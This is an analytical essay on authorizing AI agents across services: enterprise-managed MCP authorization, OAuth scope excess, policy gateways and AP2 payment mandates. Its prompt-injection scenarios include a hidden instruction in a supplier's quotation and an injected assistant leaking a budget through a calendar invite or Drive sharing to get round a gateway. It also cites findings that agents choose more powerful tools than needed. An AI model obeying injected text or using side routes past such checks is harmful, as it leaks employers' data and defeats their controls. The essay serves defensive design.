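A stronger argument for the ID-JAG is that it protects against mixing up accounts. Many people are signed in to a private and a work account in the same browser. An employee could pick the private Google account by mistake and connect family documents to the employer's assistant, or let the assistant save the company's budget in a private Drive. An ID-JAG identifies the work account, so employees don't have to choose one or watch for this mistake.

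However, removing the consent screen often removes the last point at which a person who knows the task looks at the permission. The employee knows that comparing one quotation with one budget sheet doesn't require access to the project tracker, but the administrator approved the connections months ago for a whole department.

The effort of approving each server also limited what agents could reach. According to the announcement, it "keeps most of them switched off", and a server that is switched off can't leak anything. Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, every server the administrator has enabled for the employee's group connects at the first sign-in. Even if the administrator has followed every rule, the assistant may then have more excess permission, such as access to design files and databases that this employee never uses. A hidden instruction in Acme's quotation could target any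 of them.

An employer can reduce the problem by enabling servers for small groups, which the extension supports. The employer can also ask the employee to approve individual actions that would be hard to undo.

### Who accepts ID-JAGs

When the MCP extension became stable in June, Okta was the first identity provider to support it. On the application side, Anthropic had added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft had added it to Visual Studio Code. Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase accepted ID-JAGs at their MCP servers, though Atlassian describes its version as a private beta. Slack was still working on support.

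The extension remains optional, so software that supports MCP's July revision may not support it. Claude appeared on the extension's launch list several weeks before Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a gradual rollout of the core revision.

ID-JAGs can cover the employee's task only if Microsoft 365 accepts them for mail and Google Workspace accepts them for files. The launch list includes neither product, but it covers only MCP servers and dates from June, so it doesn't rule out support elsewhere or later. Visual Studio Code's support isn't evidence that Outlook accepts ID-JAGs, because the editor presents them to other vendors' servers rather than accepting them. An employer should plan on separate grants at Microsoft and Google until each company confirms that it accepts ID-JAGs for the relevant data.

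### Without a shared identity provider

The draft applies only where the receiving vendor already trusts the same identity provider for sign-in. Vendors that sell software to the employer for its staff may meet this condition, but Acme is unlikely to, because the employee probably has an ordinary customer account there with a password.

Acme could agree to trust the employer's Okta, but, as with Entra, it would have to match the employer's staff to customer accounts. It would also have to recognise the chat application as a client, and repeat this work for every identity provider it trusts. With three hundred small customers, it would have three hundred issuers to maintain, and a mistake with any of them could let a stranger place orders on a customer's account.

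A large public sign-in service would need less work. The May revision extends the draft beyond workplaces to customer accounts. If Acme let customers sign in with their Microsoft accounts, Microsoft could in principle issue ID-JAGs for Acme's shop. Both companies would have to support this, and Microsoft would be vouching for the customer without knowing what the customer's employer allows them to buy.

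Otherwise the assistant has to ask Acme directly. If the shop runs an MCP server with its own authorization server, the assistant can discover the authorization server, and the employee can sign in and approve the connection. Acme will then know that this customer account's holder agreed to let the application place orders, but not whether the employer agreed, because nobody Acme trusts has confirmed that.

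## One policy in services with different permission models

Even when a vendor accepts another company's decision, it can grant only the permissions it has defined. The employee's instruction allows the assistant to read Acme's quotation and the budget sheet and to draft a reply, but not to send it. Neither Microsoft nor Google offers a permission that matches this policy exactly, so someone has to translate it into the permissions each company does offer. The translation usually allows more than the policy did.

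### The closest available grant

Let W be the set of operations the employee meant to allow. A service offers fixed bundles of operations, such as OAuth scopes, and a grant F consists of one or more of these bundles. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, writes A(F) for all the operations that F allows. The grant covers the task if

W ⊆ A(F)

and the excess permission is

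A(F) \ W

which means everything in A(F) that is not in W. The best available grant covers the task and has no smaller alternative that also covers it. It leaves no excess only if some combination of bundles happens to equal W, which is unlikely because vendors didn't design their bundles around one employee's errand.

Suppose some of the employer's staff use Outlook, others use Gmail, and the same policy applies to both. This example covers only five things an assistant might do with a mailbox.

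| Operation | In W? | Microsoft Graph: Mail.ReadWrite | Gmail: gmail.readonly with gmail.compose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Acme's quotation | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Create a draft | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read other mail | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete other mail | No | Allowed | Refused |
| Send mail | No | Refused | Allowed |

The excess permissions are reading and deleting other mail on Graph, and reading other mail and sending mail on Gmail. Under the same employer policy, only assistants on Graph can delete mail, and only those on Gmail can send it.

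### Google and Microsoft compared

The same thing happens with each of the employee's wishes about mail and files.

| What the employee wants | Closest permission at Google | Closest permission at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply but do not send it | gmail.compose, which also allows sending | Mail.ReadWrite without Mail.Send, which also allows reading and deleting other mail |
| Read only mail from Acme | gmail.readonly, which covers the whole mailbox | Mail.Read, which covers the whole mailbox |
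| Read only the budget sheet | drive.file, which covers only chosen files but also allows editing | Files.SelectedOperations.Selected, with the read role on that one file |

Google lists four Gmail scopes for managing drafts, one of them only for add-ons, and all four also allow sending. Google classifies the scope that only sends mail as "sensitive" and gmail.compose as "restricted", a stricter category that can require a security assessment. These categories seem to reflect how much data an application can see more than what it can do on the user's behalf.

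Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending, but none that lets an application create a draft without access to the rest of the mailbox. A developer, poiuytrez (2021), asked for one in *Mail.Write permission granularity*, noting that Google has a scope for adding messages to a mailbox. Microsoft is now narrowing Mail.ReadWrite somewhat. According to its *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026), from 31 December an application will need a stronger permission, approved by an administrator, to change the subject, body or recipients of mail that is not a draft. The assistant will still be able to edit its drafts with Mail.ReadWrite. The announcement doesn't mention deletion.

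Neither company has an ordinary mail permission that filters by sender. Outlook add-ins come close, because Microsoft's *Understanding Outlook add-in permissions* describes a level limited to a single item. The employee could open Acme's quotation and start the assistant from there, but this would not work if the assistant had to find the quotation itself. An employer could instead direct Acme's mail to a separate mailbox and give the assistant access only to that.

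Microsoft's Selected permissions for files are unusually precise, but they take more work to set up. An administrator must consent to the permission for the application, someone must assign the application a role on the particular file, and the application must obtain a token containing the permission. The application can't access anything until someone assigns it a role. Whoever does so needs far-reaching rights, such as full control over the site that holds the file. Assigning the role also stops the file from inheriting access settings from its folder, and Microsoft limits how many items can have their own settings.

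Google's drive.file is much easier for the employee, who only has to choose the file. Microsoft's nearest equivalent, *Files.ReadWrite.Selected*, is a preview permission that lasts several hours after a user selects a file. According to its entry in a public catalogue of Graph permissions, it works only with extensions for opening Office files, and developers should not use it to call Graph directly.

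Microsoft's permissions can therefore limit the assistant to reading a single file, but the budget sheet is stored with Google. An employer that used Gmail for mail and SharePoint for files could limit the assistant's file access to exactly that sheet, but would have to give it permission to send mail.

### More than one smallest grant

Some tasks have no single smallest grant, because several grants cover the task and each allows something the others don't. Xu measured how often this happens, using the tables that Microsoft and Google publish of which permissions allow which operations. It was true of between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, depending on the type of access, and 3.2% on Google.

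One of Xu's examples is an application that manages other applications' registrations on Graph. One grant that is sufficient for this task allows 243 operations, of which 153 change something. Another allows 297, but only 20 change anything. An employer worried about leaks might prefer the first grant, while one worried about sabotage might prefer the second.

Microsoft gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but an administrator cannot always use the level to choose the narrower of two permissions. For a task involving OAuth permission grants, Xu found two alternatives at level 4, one giving access to 355 operations and the other to 11.

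Xu built the tasks from the structure of the tables rather than from records of agents' activity, so the percentages don't show how often an employer would face this problem. The tables also omit limits on individual files or mailboxes. Still, the examples show that "use the least privilege" is sometimes an incomplete instruction.

Language models are good at avoiding obviously excessive grants when asked. Xu gave six frontier models a mixture of minimal and larger grants and told them to add as little authority as possible. They chose a minimal grant in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Three measures counted the operations a grant allowed, the changes it could make and the services it reached. The fourth recorded whether it included administrative functions.

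Models do worse when nobody draws their attention to the choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. This is compatible with Xu's result because Xu's models were comparing permissions, while these agents were trying to complete tasks.

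Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This seems right for an administrator setting up the assistant for a department, but an employee who wants a quotation checked quickly probably won't study two lists of Graph operations.

Changing the plan can reduce excess permission more than choosing carefully among grants. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a permission can be necessary for one plan but not for another that does the same job. At an employer that uses Gmail, the assistant could write the reply in the chat, and the employee could spend a few seconds pasting it into a message. The assistant would then not need Gmail's permission to create drafts, which also allows sending mail.

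### Remedies that depend on the service

Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension defined in RFC 9396, replaces a scope's fixed label with a structured description. If a mail service defined a suitable type, the assistant could ask for this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "mail_access",
  "actions": ["read", "create_draft"],
  "correspondent": "acme.example"
}]
```

The authorization server could show the employee these details at the consent prompt and pass them to the mail service with the token. But the standard leaves the meaning of each type to whoever defines it, and "mail_access" is invented for this example. Microsoft or Google would have to define such a type, display it clearly and check every request against it. Until then, an authorization server that doesn't recognise the type will refuse the authorization request.

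A shared policy language addresses a different problem, that administrators express the same rule differently in every system. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, could state the mail policy once:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing-assistant",
  action in [Action::"readMail", Action::"createDraft"],
  resource
)
when { resource.correspondent == "acme.example" };
```

Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, so this policy also prevents the assistant from sending mail. The software that runs the policy still has to determine the value of "correspondent". For an incoming message, that could be the address in the "From" line, which a fraudster can forge, or a domain that the mail system has verified. The same Cedar policy could therefore mean different things in two services. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) say in *MiniScope* that writing correct policies in such languages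 takes considerable expertise.

AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the request that an enforcement point sends to a decision point. The request contains a subject, an action, a resource and any relevant context, and the decision point returns a yes or no. The decision point could evaluate the Cedar policy above or use another method, so the employer could replace its policy engine without rewriting every application that calls it.

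Like Ibrahim and Li's graph of relationships, AuthZEN works only if the service queries an outside server about permissions. Google would also have to decide what to do if the employer's server was down. Relying on the employer's server may be reasonable for software the employer runs itself, but a large public service has little reason to let thousands of customers' servers delay its responses. AuthZEN also standardises only the format of the query, not the meaning of words such as "read".

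All three remedies therefore depend on Microsoft, Google or Acme changing its own checks. An employer that doesn't want to wait can put a gateway in front of their services.

### A gateway that holds the credentials

The gateway keeps the real access tokens, and the assistant receives only a credential for the gateway. To create a draft in Gmail, the assistant sends the call to the gateway, which checks the employer's policy, attaches the Gmail token and forwards the call. If the assistant tries to send a message, the gateway blocks the call, even though the Gmail token would have allowed it.

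If V is the set of operations the gateway lets through, the assistant can perform only A(F) ∩ V. The grant at Gmail is as broad as before, but the gateway now holds it, so anyone who breaks into the gateway can also perform the operations it blocks for the assistant.

How much the gateway can remove depends on what it checks. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish limits on which tools an agent can see, which of them it can use based on what the current step needs, what arguments it can supply, how much data a call can return, and what another agent receives when it takes over part of the work. Many products limit only the list of tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, found that those it covered controlled which tools an agent had but did not authorize each call by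 default.

MiniScope and AC4A, two research systems, place such a check between the agent and the services, but they get their permissions from different sources.

#### MiniScope

Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope around the scopes that services already publish. For each scope, MiniScope looks up the methods it allows. If all the methods under one scope also fall under another, MiniScope places the narrower scope below the broader one. This produces a hierarchy without anyone having to write a policy. A request then goes through these steps:

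1. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers all of them, where a scope costs more the more methods it allows. It treats this as an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which each scope is either chosen or not.
3. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks. The user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
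4. MiniScope checks each call the agent makes and attaches the user's real credentials only if the granted scopes cover it.

Suppose a message about a film night contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. An agent that obeys will change its plan, and the new plan needs permission to delete mail. The user sees a request for broader access while the agent is handling a simple reply, and can refuse it.

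Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model generated for ten real services, including Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and Slack. They also gave five language models the same plans and scope tables and asked them to choose the smallest permissions. The proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases and the open models in 20–34%. In tasks that used several services, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many.

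Newer models would probably score better. The comparison also treats MiniScope's answer as correct by definition, but its cost rule has to break ties of the kind Xu describes, so some of the models' mistakes may have been defensible choices. The difference in speed is clearer. In tasks that used several services, an agent took 4.91 seconds without a permission check, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions.

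Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the minimum needed for the actions those connectors offered. They found six connectors that requested more permissions than they needed.

| Connector | Methods its permissions allowed | Methods under MiniScope's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT for Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
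| ChatGPT for Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT for Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude for Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude for Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only features for reading mail but had permission to change and delete it. The figures date from late 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since. The figures suggest that some excess permission comes from developers requesting more than they need, which is easier to fix than the scopes a vendor defines.

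Users still have to answer MiniScope's confirmation prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, these appeared for 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

MiniScope's main weakness for the employee's task is that it checks permissions by scope. The Gmail scope that allows drafts also allows sending, so once the user has granted it, MiniScope would let the assistant do both. Zhu and colleagues say their design could check individual methods instead, but that the user would then have to answer more questions.

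MiniScope also relies on the services' documentation, from which Zhu and colleagues concluded that Mail.ReadWrite does not include Mail.Read, despite the names. But a Microsoft program manager wrote, in a comment under the company's announcement about mail permissions, that Mail.ReadWrite includes everything Mail.Read can do. Microsoft is more likely to know what its service allows, so the published tables probably led Zhu and colleagues to the wrong conclusion.

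#### AC4A

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines permissions over resources instead of using the vendor's scopes. It represents a calendar, for example, as a tree of years, months and days. A permission combines part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. Permission for a month covers all its days.

For every call, a function written for that application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted:

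remaining = needed \ granted

AC4A allows a call only if the agent's permissions cover everything the call requests. If the agent has permission to read data for June and asks for 1 June to 15 July, AC4A refuses the call because the permission doesn't cover July. Its dashboard shows the user which permission was missing.

AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use a browser. A configuration file links parts of a web page to resources, and before the agent views the page, AC4A hides the parts the agent isn't allowed to see. Otherwise, an agent that loses access through a programming interface might find the same information on the website.

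Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June, the agent could not read July or create an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but not book one until the user granted permission for that flight, and even then it could not read the credit card. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but Sharma and Grossman don't report how often it blocks legitimate work or how long users take to set it up.

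AC4A could express "only mail from Acme" if someone arranged the mailbox by sender and wrote the function that maps calls to resources. But a call to open a message usually contains only the message's identifier, not its sender, so the function would need access to the mailbox to look up the sender.

Sharma and Grossman consider these mappings the most important practical limitation. They wrote one for Outlook Calendar's website without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it. AC4A also leaves any part of a page that the mapping doesn't mention visible, so an omission exposes information. And it can't yet express a condition on an amount, such as requiring a purchase to be under $200, except by treating cheap purchases as a separate resource.

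MiniScope would be much easier to introduce across many services than AC4A, because the vendors have already published most of what it needs. AC4A better matches what the employee actually wants, but somebody has to describe every service in detail and keep the descriptions up to date.

### Restrictions that get lost on the way

A gateway adds one more place where a policy's meaning can change. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system correctly records the content and the recipient, but when it issues a credential for the mail service, it requests a general permission to send mail. If the agent then sends the summary to Bob, the mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the message, so the user's restriction is violated even though every component followed its own rules.

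Zhou and Zhang state the condition that such a system should satisfy. In the notation used here, it is

α(E) ⊆ W

where E is the set of effects that all the credentials and checks together still allow, and α translates each technical effect into the terms of the policy. Sending a message to Bob is an effect in E, and its translation, "Bob receives the summary", is not in W. The condition therefore fails even if the agent never sends the message, because nothing would stop it. This makes it a stricter standard than observing that an agent has behaved well so far.

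The translation α is the difficult part. A computer can check the condition if the policy and the effects are written in a simple enough formal language, if α captures every effect, and if the agent can't act outside the monitored channels. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool should come with an "effect contract" listing the resources it may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make elsewhere.

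Such contracts would help a gateway considerably, but only if they are accurate. A spreadsheet tool might start sending its contents to an outside analysis service while keeping the same name and inputs. The gateway would then continue to approve calls based on an outdated contract. Zhou and Zhang propose detecting such changes by comparing versions of a tool and watching its network traffic. For a tool that runs on another company's servers, the employer would mostly depend on that company's honesty and diligence.

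### Can one gateway control the agent everywhere?

Gateways appeal to employers because a single policy seems much simpler than separate settings at every vendor. That policy controls the agent everywhere only if every call passes through the gateway, the gateway can determine what each call will do, and no service offers another way to achieve the same effect.

An employer can ensure that every call passes through the gateway if it runs the assistant itself and gives it no other credentials or network access. The employer has less control over an assistant that runs on the developer's servers and keeps its own Google token there, because its calls go directly to Google. An assistant that works in the employee's browser can use any service the employee is signed in to. As with the ID-JAG, the employer would have to close these other routes separately in each vendor's settings, even with a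 single gateway.

The gateway can determine the effects of some calls more easily than others. It can distinguish a call that creates a draft from one that sends a message. It can enforce "only mail from Acme" by fetching each message, checking the sender and withholding mail from anyone else. The effects are harder to determine when the assistant asks a tool to "update the supplier record", because the tool may also notify the supplier or start an approval process. Even a call whose effects are fully known may be wrong for the task, and detecting this requires checking where the call's arguments came from.

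The weakest assumption is that there is no other route. Suppose the gateway blocks all calls that send mail, and small print in Acme's quotation has led the assistant to try to reveal the budget. If the assistant may use the calendar, it can invite Acme's salesperson to a meeting and put the budget in the description, and the calendar service will email the invitation. If it may change sharing settings in Drive, it can share the sheet. A rule against "sending mail" doesn't cover these actions, although they have the effect the employer wanted to prevent.

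Permissions also overlap. Of the 23,852 Google methods that Xu examined, 10,859 can be authorized by more than one scope, and one method has 73 alternatives. If an administrator removes a scope at Google to back up the gateway's rule, another scope may still allow the same call.

So the claim is true only if the employer runs the assistant itself, the operation's effects are clear from the call, and someone has looked for other ways to achieve those effects. Within those limits a gateway is well worth having, especially for Gmail, where it is the only practical way to let an assistant create drafts but not send them.

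The gateway should not replace narrow permissions at the services. If the gateway fails or the assistant gets around it, Microsoft will still block messages from an assistant without Mail.Send, but Gmail will send them for any assistant with permission to create drafts. The gateway can block an order above $500 to Acme's shop, but the shop will accept the same order if the assistant places it through the employee's browser.

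## Authority to pay

A spending limit would be much harder to avoid if both the gateway and the companies that handle the payment checked it, but those companies would need a more detailed permission than the ones used for mail and documents.

An agent does no harm by reading a supplier's quotation twice, but if it pays for the same order twice, the buyer is charged double. Permission to pay therefore has to specify an amount, a payee, a period and a number of uses, none of which an ordinary OAuth scope expresses. Mistaken payments can also be permanent. A cardholder can often dispute a charge and get the money back, but someone who sends a wire or cryptocurrency transfer usually can't.

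Only Microsoft decides whether to hand over the quotation, but any of four companies may refuse a card payment to Acme: Acme itself, its payment processor, the card network and the bank that issued the card. Each needs to be able to check the permission, although Acme does not need to know the employee's spending limit and the bank does not need to know what is in the parcel.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

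Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give these companies a common way to check an agent's purchase. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added support for payments that an agent makes while the user is away, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay.

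AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. It requires companies to check mandates in deterministic code, even if a language model runs the rest of their shop.

A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money. Each can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorizing one particular purchase.

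| Mandate | What it authorizes | Who signs it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Buying certain goods from certain shops | The user | The shop |
| Closed checkout | One order, which the shop has also signed | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The shop |
| Open payment | Payments within limits on amount, payee, card and date | The user | The credential provider, the shop's payment processor and, where involved, the card network |
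| Closed payment | One payment for that order | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The same companies as for the open payment mandate |

The credential provider is a company, such as a digital wallet, that holds the user's payment details. Users approve on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, such as one in a wallet app or a browser. The signature can come from a key tied to a credential that a bank or another issuer gave the user. Alternatively, the agent's provider can sign and vouch that the user agreed. Acme would probably prefer the first method because trusting one issuer would let it accept many agents. The second method requires it to trust each agent provider separately.

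If the employee is present, the purchase runs like this:

1. The assistant assembles the order, and Acme signs a checkout that lists the goods and the price.
2. The assistant selects a card through the credential provider and drafts both closed mandates. Each contains a hash of Acme's signed checkout.
3. The trusted surface shows the employee the order. The employee approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
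4. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. Acme compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed and passes the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout.
6. Acme and the processor return signed receipts.

This is close to an ordinary online purchase, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary checkout can often replace it.

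AP2 is more useful when the employee is absent. The employee approves the two open mandates in advance, and the assistant later signs the closed ones with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so nobody else can use a stolen copy. Acme and the payment companies then check the closed mandates against every condition in the open ones. If they can't evaluate a condition, they must refuse, but they can return an error that brings the employee back to approve the order.

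Shops don't have to support mandates. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an AP2-compatible standard for how agents shop, activates them only if both the shop and the agent's platform have declared support.

### The mandates for the Acme order

Suppose Acme has quoted $200 for an LP-40 label printer, and the employee wants the assistant to be able to reorder that model during December. With readable names in place of keys and hashes, and without the signatures, the open checkout mandate might contain this:

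```
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "acme", "name": "Acme" }] },
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{
        "id": "line-1",
        "acceptable_items": [
          { "id": "LP-40", "title": "Label printer" }
        ],
        "quantity": 1
      }] }
  ],
  "cnf": "public-key-of-the-assistant",
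  "exp": 1798761600
}
```

The open payment mandate contains the spending limits:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 50000 },
    { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
      "frequency": "ON_DEMAND" },
    { "type": "payment.budget",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 1000.00 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
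      "allowed": [{ "id": "acme", "name": "Acme" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash-of-open-checkout-mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": "public-key-of-the-assistant",
  "exp": 1798761600
}
```

The goods in Acme's checkout have to match the list exactly, so Acme can't add an extended warranty as a separate item. The $500 limit alone would not have prevented this.

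AP2's budget constraint adds up everything the agent spends under one mandate and never resets, so it can't set a monthly limit by itself. These mandates therefore expire at midnight on 31 December, and the employee would have to approve new ones for January.

AP2 defines the amount range in cents, so 50000 means $500, but its documentation's example of a budget, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. If one company wrote a $1,000 budget as 100000, meaning cents, and another read the number as dollars, the assistant could spend $100,000.

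Neither mandate refers to the budget sheet, so neither includes the condition "if the price fits". The assistant still compares the price with the budget. The employee could look up the budget and lower the maximum accordingly, which is safer but leaves less for the assistant to do. A developer could also define a new type of constraint, but any company that didn't recognise it would have to reject the mandate.

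When the assistant places the order, it signs the two closed mandates:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.1",
  "checkout_jwt": "signed-by-acme: one LP-40, 200 USD",
  "checkout_hash": "h7Qx2"
}

{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "h7Qx2",
  "payee": { "id": "acme", "name": "Acme" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 20000, "currency": "USD" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "company-card", "type": "card" }
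}
```

The checkout hash and the transaction ID are the same, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order. Each closed mandate also carries a hash that ties it to its open mandate. Acme receives only the checkout mandates and doesn't normally learn that the employee would have paid up to $500, though it may see that limit if it processes its own payments.

The mandates show that the employee agreed to the purchase, but not that the employer lets this employee spend its money. A company card is partial evidence of that permission, because the employer chose to give the employee the card.

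### Related protocols and the work at FIDO

Several other protocols for shopping agents appeared at about the same time. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way to authenticate agents to shops, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe as a standard for agent checkout. Mastercard developed a fourth design, Verifiable Intent, with Google.

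| Protocol | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is making this request? |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | How do an agent and a shop complete a checkout? |
| AP2 | What did the user authorize, and does this purchase fit? |
| Verifiable Intent | What evidence shows a bank or shop what the user approved? |

A shop that uses the Trusted Agent Protocol could tell the assistant from an unknown bot, but it would need another way to learn about the $500 limit. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's closest rival is probably UCP, since both organise the purchase itself.

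Verifiable Intent is harder to distinguish from AP2. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, lists its three elements: a link between the user and a cryptographic key, statements of what the user allowed, and selective disclosure, which shows each company only the details it needs. AP2's mandates already do much of this, but Verifiable Intent adds evidence that also works with other payment protocols. A bank could therefore check the employee's approval in the same way whichever protocol the assistant used, without relying on logs kept by the assistant's developer.

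Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. On 28 April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced two working groups on agents. The Agentic Authentication group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how users delegate actions to agents and how services recognise those agents. The Payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is using the two designs as starting points for its specifications.

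According to PPC Land (2026), the alliance said work had begun but gave no date for draft specifications. Employers should therefore treat AP2 as a proposal that FIDO's members may change, though developers can build on version 0.2 for now. FIDO's members include card networks, which is encouraging because a payment standard is of little use unless they adopt it.

### When two orders spend the same money

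Suppose the assistant has spent $700 of its $1,000 by the middle of December. Two copies of it then each order a $200 printer at the same moment. The credential provider checks each order against the $700, finds that the total would be $900, and approves both. The assistant has now spent $1,100, although every signature was valid and each order was below $500.

Checking signatures can't prevent this, because both orders are genuine. It also can't prevent a replay, in which someone submits the same authorization again, but that problem needs a different solution.

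A single-use credential prevents replay. The verifier records a unique number, or nonce, from each mandate it accepts and refuses any later request with the same number. It has to check and record the number in one atomic step, which no other request can interrupt. Otherwise it could accept two copies that arrive together, because it might check both before recording the number.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tested such a verifier at eBay. They also added a check on the setting in which an agent uses a mandate. The signed mandate contains this hash, where ‖ joins the values together:

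H = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

The verifier recomputes the hash from the incoming request. If someone redirects the mandate to another shop, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses the payment. Lan and colleagues compared four versions of the verifier in a simulation with many concurrent requests.

| Checks | Same mandate again, in the same setting | Mandate redirected to another task or shop |
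|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Missed | Missed |
| With single use | Stopped | Missed |
| With the check on the setting | Missed | Stopped |
| With both | Stopped | Stopped |

The full version stopped all of the attacks without refusing any legitimate requests, while the basic version stopped none. These results follow almost directly from the design. A verifier built to refuse repeated numbers will catch all of them as long as its database works, and a verifier with neither check cannot catch any of the attacks.

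In a simulation with a mock shop, at 10,000 transactions a second, the full check took about 3.8 milliseconds on average, most of it spent verifying the signature. Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave out the other checks, although the simulation can't show how they would perform across several companies.

Lan and colleagues published in February, before version 0.2 tied each closed mandate more firmly to one checkout and one open mandate. Their verifier would still approve the two printer orders, because each has its own mandate with its own number.

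Preventing the overspending requires atomic reservation. Let L be the limit, S the amount already spent, and H the amount on hold for orders that haven't finished. The verifier accepts a new order for amount a only if

S + H + a ≤ L

and adds a to H in the same atomic step. For the two printers, this gives:

| Order | Spent | On hold | New order | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to arrive | $700 | $0 | $200 | $900 | Accepted, and $200 goes on hold |
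| Next | $700 | $200 | $200 | $1,100 | Refused |

When a payment succeeds, the verifier moves its amount from H to S. If the payment fails, it releases the hold.

A system from Blackburn and colleagues, who work for the vendor ChainIT, first reserves the money and then issues a single-use credential. The credential lasts seconds to minutes and is tied to a hash of the exact transaction, including the payee, amount and destination account. The component that submits the payment recomputes the hash and uses up the credential. If a fraudster changes a supplier's bank details after someone approves the payment, the hash no longer matches and the payment stops.

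Blackburn and colleagues illustrate reservation with a purchasing agent that has $5,000 of its monthly allowance left when two $4,000 requests arrive together. The system reserves the money for one request and refuses the other. The arithmetic shows that reservation works if the step really is atomic. But Blackburn and colleagues report no tests of the system, so anyone thinking of buying the product can't tell from the example how fast it is or how it handles failures.

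If the connection drops after the assistant submits an order but before Acme replies, the assistant can't tell whether Acme has charged the card. Blackburn and colleagues want the system to look up the original payment before it tries again. The money should stay on hold in the meantime, even if that delays another order, because releasing it early could allow the same overspending.

### Who should keep count?

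AP2 requires whoever evaluates a budget to keep a running total and add each approved amount to it. But it doesn't require the check and the addition to happen in one atomic step, so a verifier could follow the rule and still approve both printers.

AP2 relies mainly on the agent to prevent this. The agent must not sign a second, overlapping closed mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping mandates but don't have to. Relying on the agent is an odd choice for a protocol that treats it as a potential attacker. Under AP2, ordinary code can guard the signing key so that the language model can't use it freely. That could work well, but neither Acme nor the bank can easily tell whether the developer has done it.

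*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, is stricter, requiring verifiers themselves to reject any closed mandate that an agent has already used. Verifiers should let an agent reuse an open mandate only if its conditions permit repeat purchases and the total stays within the limit. This seems right, because the companies that move the money can refuse a payment even if the agent has been compromised. Verifiers may take time to support these checks, though. FARIGATE, a small vendor whose gateway verifies AP2 mandates, does not yet enforce budgets or limits on repeat purchases.

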